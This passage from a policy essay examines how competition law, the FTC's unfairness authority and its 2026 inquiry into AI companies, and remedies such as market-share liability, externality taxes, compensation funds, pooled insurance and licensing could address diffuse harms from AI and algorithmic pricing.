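Competition law also leaves out some tenants. The renters' settlement covers only people in buildings with a RealPage licence, and US federal courts have disagreed about whether buyers can claim when a firm outside a cartel raises its prices to match. The EU's Court of Justice allowed such claims in 2014, in a case about a cartel of lift makers, so a tenant in Europe might do better. But these claims all require an agreement, so tenants might have no case if landlords' algorithms learned independently to keep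 rents high. Because the defendants settled, judges have not yet decided how to distinguish an agreement from independent pricing, and a legal expert quoted by Strupp does not regard the case as the final word on algorithmic pricing.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can act against deceptive or unfair practices without waiting for a victim to sue. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Under the agency's long-standing policy, a small harm to many people can be substantial. The FTC's authority therefore suits diffuse effects much better than negligence law does, because the agency can add up losses that would be too small for separate lawsuits.

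The victims do not have to be the company's customers either. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against Neovi, whose website let people create cheques without properly verifying that they controlled the bank accounts. Fraudsters used it to take money from strangers. The court held Neovi responsible for an unfair practice even though the fraudsters had chosen the victims.

The FTC's current inquiry into AI companies began in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency wanted documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Investigators can use the marketing material to compare what the companies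 promised with what they did. The same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

Later in October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that people at other AI companies had received such demands too, and that Anthropic thinks the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. So far it is only an investigation, and its known subjects are security and honesty, not jobs or shared knowledge. A 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the FTC to recover money for victims, so the investigation may be more likely to lead to an order to change a product than to compensation.

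Consumer law also depends on officials choosing to use it. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that news of the inquiry came a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory agreement at the White House. Anthropic has warned investors that it expects disproportionate government scrutiny. An agency that can act without a victim's lawsuit can respond quickly to a new kind of harm, but it can also favour or punish particular companies.

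### Remedies when nobody can identify a culprit

Legislators and courts have other ways to deal with a harm that has many small causes. For each, the table shows who pays first and what somebody has to measure. Companies can usually pass some of the cost on to customers.

| Remedy | Who pays first | What somebody has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Market-share liability | Every company that sold the harmful kind of product | The loss that the products caused, and each company's share of the market |
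| Tax on external costs | Whoever carries out the harmful activity | The amount of activity, and the cost of each unit to other people |
| Compensation fund | The industry, through a levy, or taxpayers | Whether a person's loss meets the fund's conditions |
| Compulsory insurance | Companies, through premiums | How likely and how large successful claims are, and whether they would come all at once |
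| Licensing | Applicants, who pay for tests and wait for approval | The harm that a system is likely to do after release |

Market-share liability comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1980. Judith Sindell blamed her tumours on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made it, and she could not find out which one had made her mother's pills. The court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would owe damages in proportion to its share unless it proved it could not have made those pills.

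Researchers who must remove machine-written pages from a collection of web text face a similar problem, because they usually cannot tell which company's model wrote a page. But DES was made to one formula, while AI models differ a lot in how often they make errors. Suppose two developers each account for half of the pages, and 1 percent of the first one's pages contain invented facts compared with 3 percent of the second one's. Dividing damages by market share would make them pay equally. A court could instead weight each share by its error rate, so that the first developer paid a quarter and the second three-quarters. That would require testing every model, including old ones that the developers may have withdrawn. The researchers would still have to prove that machine-written pages had caused their costs.

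A tax can work without a lawsuit. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments should tax an activity by the amount it costs outsiders. If every thousand of Wikipedia's 88 billion automated page views in 2025 cost the site 10 cents in servers and staff, the total would be $8.8 million. A charge of 10 cents per thousand views would make the crawlers' owners pay that cost and give them a reason to stop copying the same page every day. A tax is less suitable for rent increases, because a higher rent is largely a transfer from tenants to landlords.

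Governments seldom know the external cost as exactly as this example assumes, and a tax at the wrong level can discourage useful work. In 1971, the economists William Baumol and Wallace Oates suggested that governments instead choose an acceptable level of the activity and adjust the tax until people reach it. The tax would still have to fall on the harmful activity itself, because a general tax on AI use would charge as much for a page of medical research as for a page of spam.

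Compensation funds pay people without first deciding who was at fault. The US has run one for vaccine injuries since 1988, financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease that a vaccine prevents. If an injury is on an official list and begins within a set time after vaccination, the claimant does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it. It would be hard to write such a list for job losses caused by AI. Adjusting for education halves the estimated job losses among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI, so the cost of a fund that paid only for losses due to AI might be uncertain by a factor of two. The fund could instead help everyone who cannot find work in certain occupations, whatever the reason, but it would then be closer to ordinary unemployment insurance.

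A flat levy also charges careful and careless developers the same amount. A government can partly correct this by charging more to developers whose products lead to more claims and by letting victims sue reckless developers separately. Adjusting the levy by claims, however, again requires tracing each harm to a developer, at least roughly.

With compulsory insurance, a small company that causes a large loss cannot avoid paying by going bankrupt. Insurers can also offer lower premiums to companies that take safety measures. But insurance pays only when somebody is liable, so it would not help the tenant whose claim a court rejects. Insurers are also wary of AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy measures to strengthen the US AI insurance market.

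Shared models are one good reason for insurers to be wary. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects ten a year, and a year with more than 20 comes less than once in 500 years. If all the companies use a single model that either works for everyone or fails for everyone, the average is still ten claims a year, but about once a century the insurer gets 1,000 at once and owes $1 billion. The nuclear industry has a similar problem. US law requires the owner of each large nuclear plant to buy private insurance up to a fixed amount, and if the damage from an accident exceeds that amount, all the owners contribute. AI developers could share their largest losses in the same way, with taxpayers or victims bearing any losses beyond the pool.

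Licensing would prevent some harms rather than compensate people for them afterwards. In September 2026, US senators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The draft addressed catastrophic risks but would also override state AI laws, so depending on its wording, it could stop states from requiring assessments of effects that the federal law did not cover.

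Large companies can afford an approval process more easily than their smaller rivals, so licensing can protect a dominant supplier from competition. A regulator can limit this by requiring licences only above a certain number of users or share of a market. The regulator also has to decide before anyone can observe most downstream effects, and a temporary licence would help with that. For example, a supplier of rent-setting software could get a licence to operate in 50 cities for two years. Before selling the software anywhere else, it would have to show that rents in those cities had not risen by more than an agreed amount compared with similar cities.
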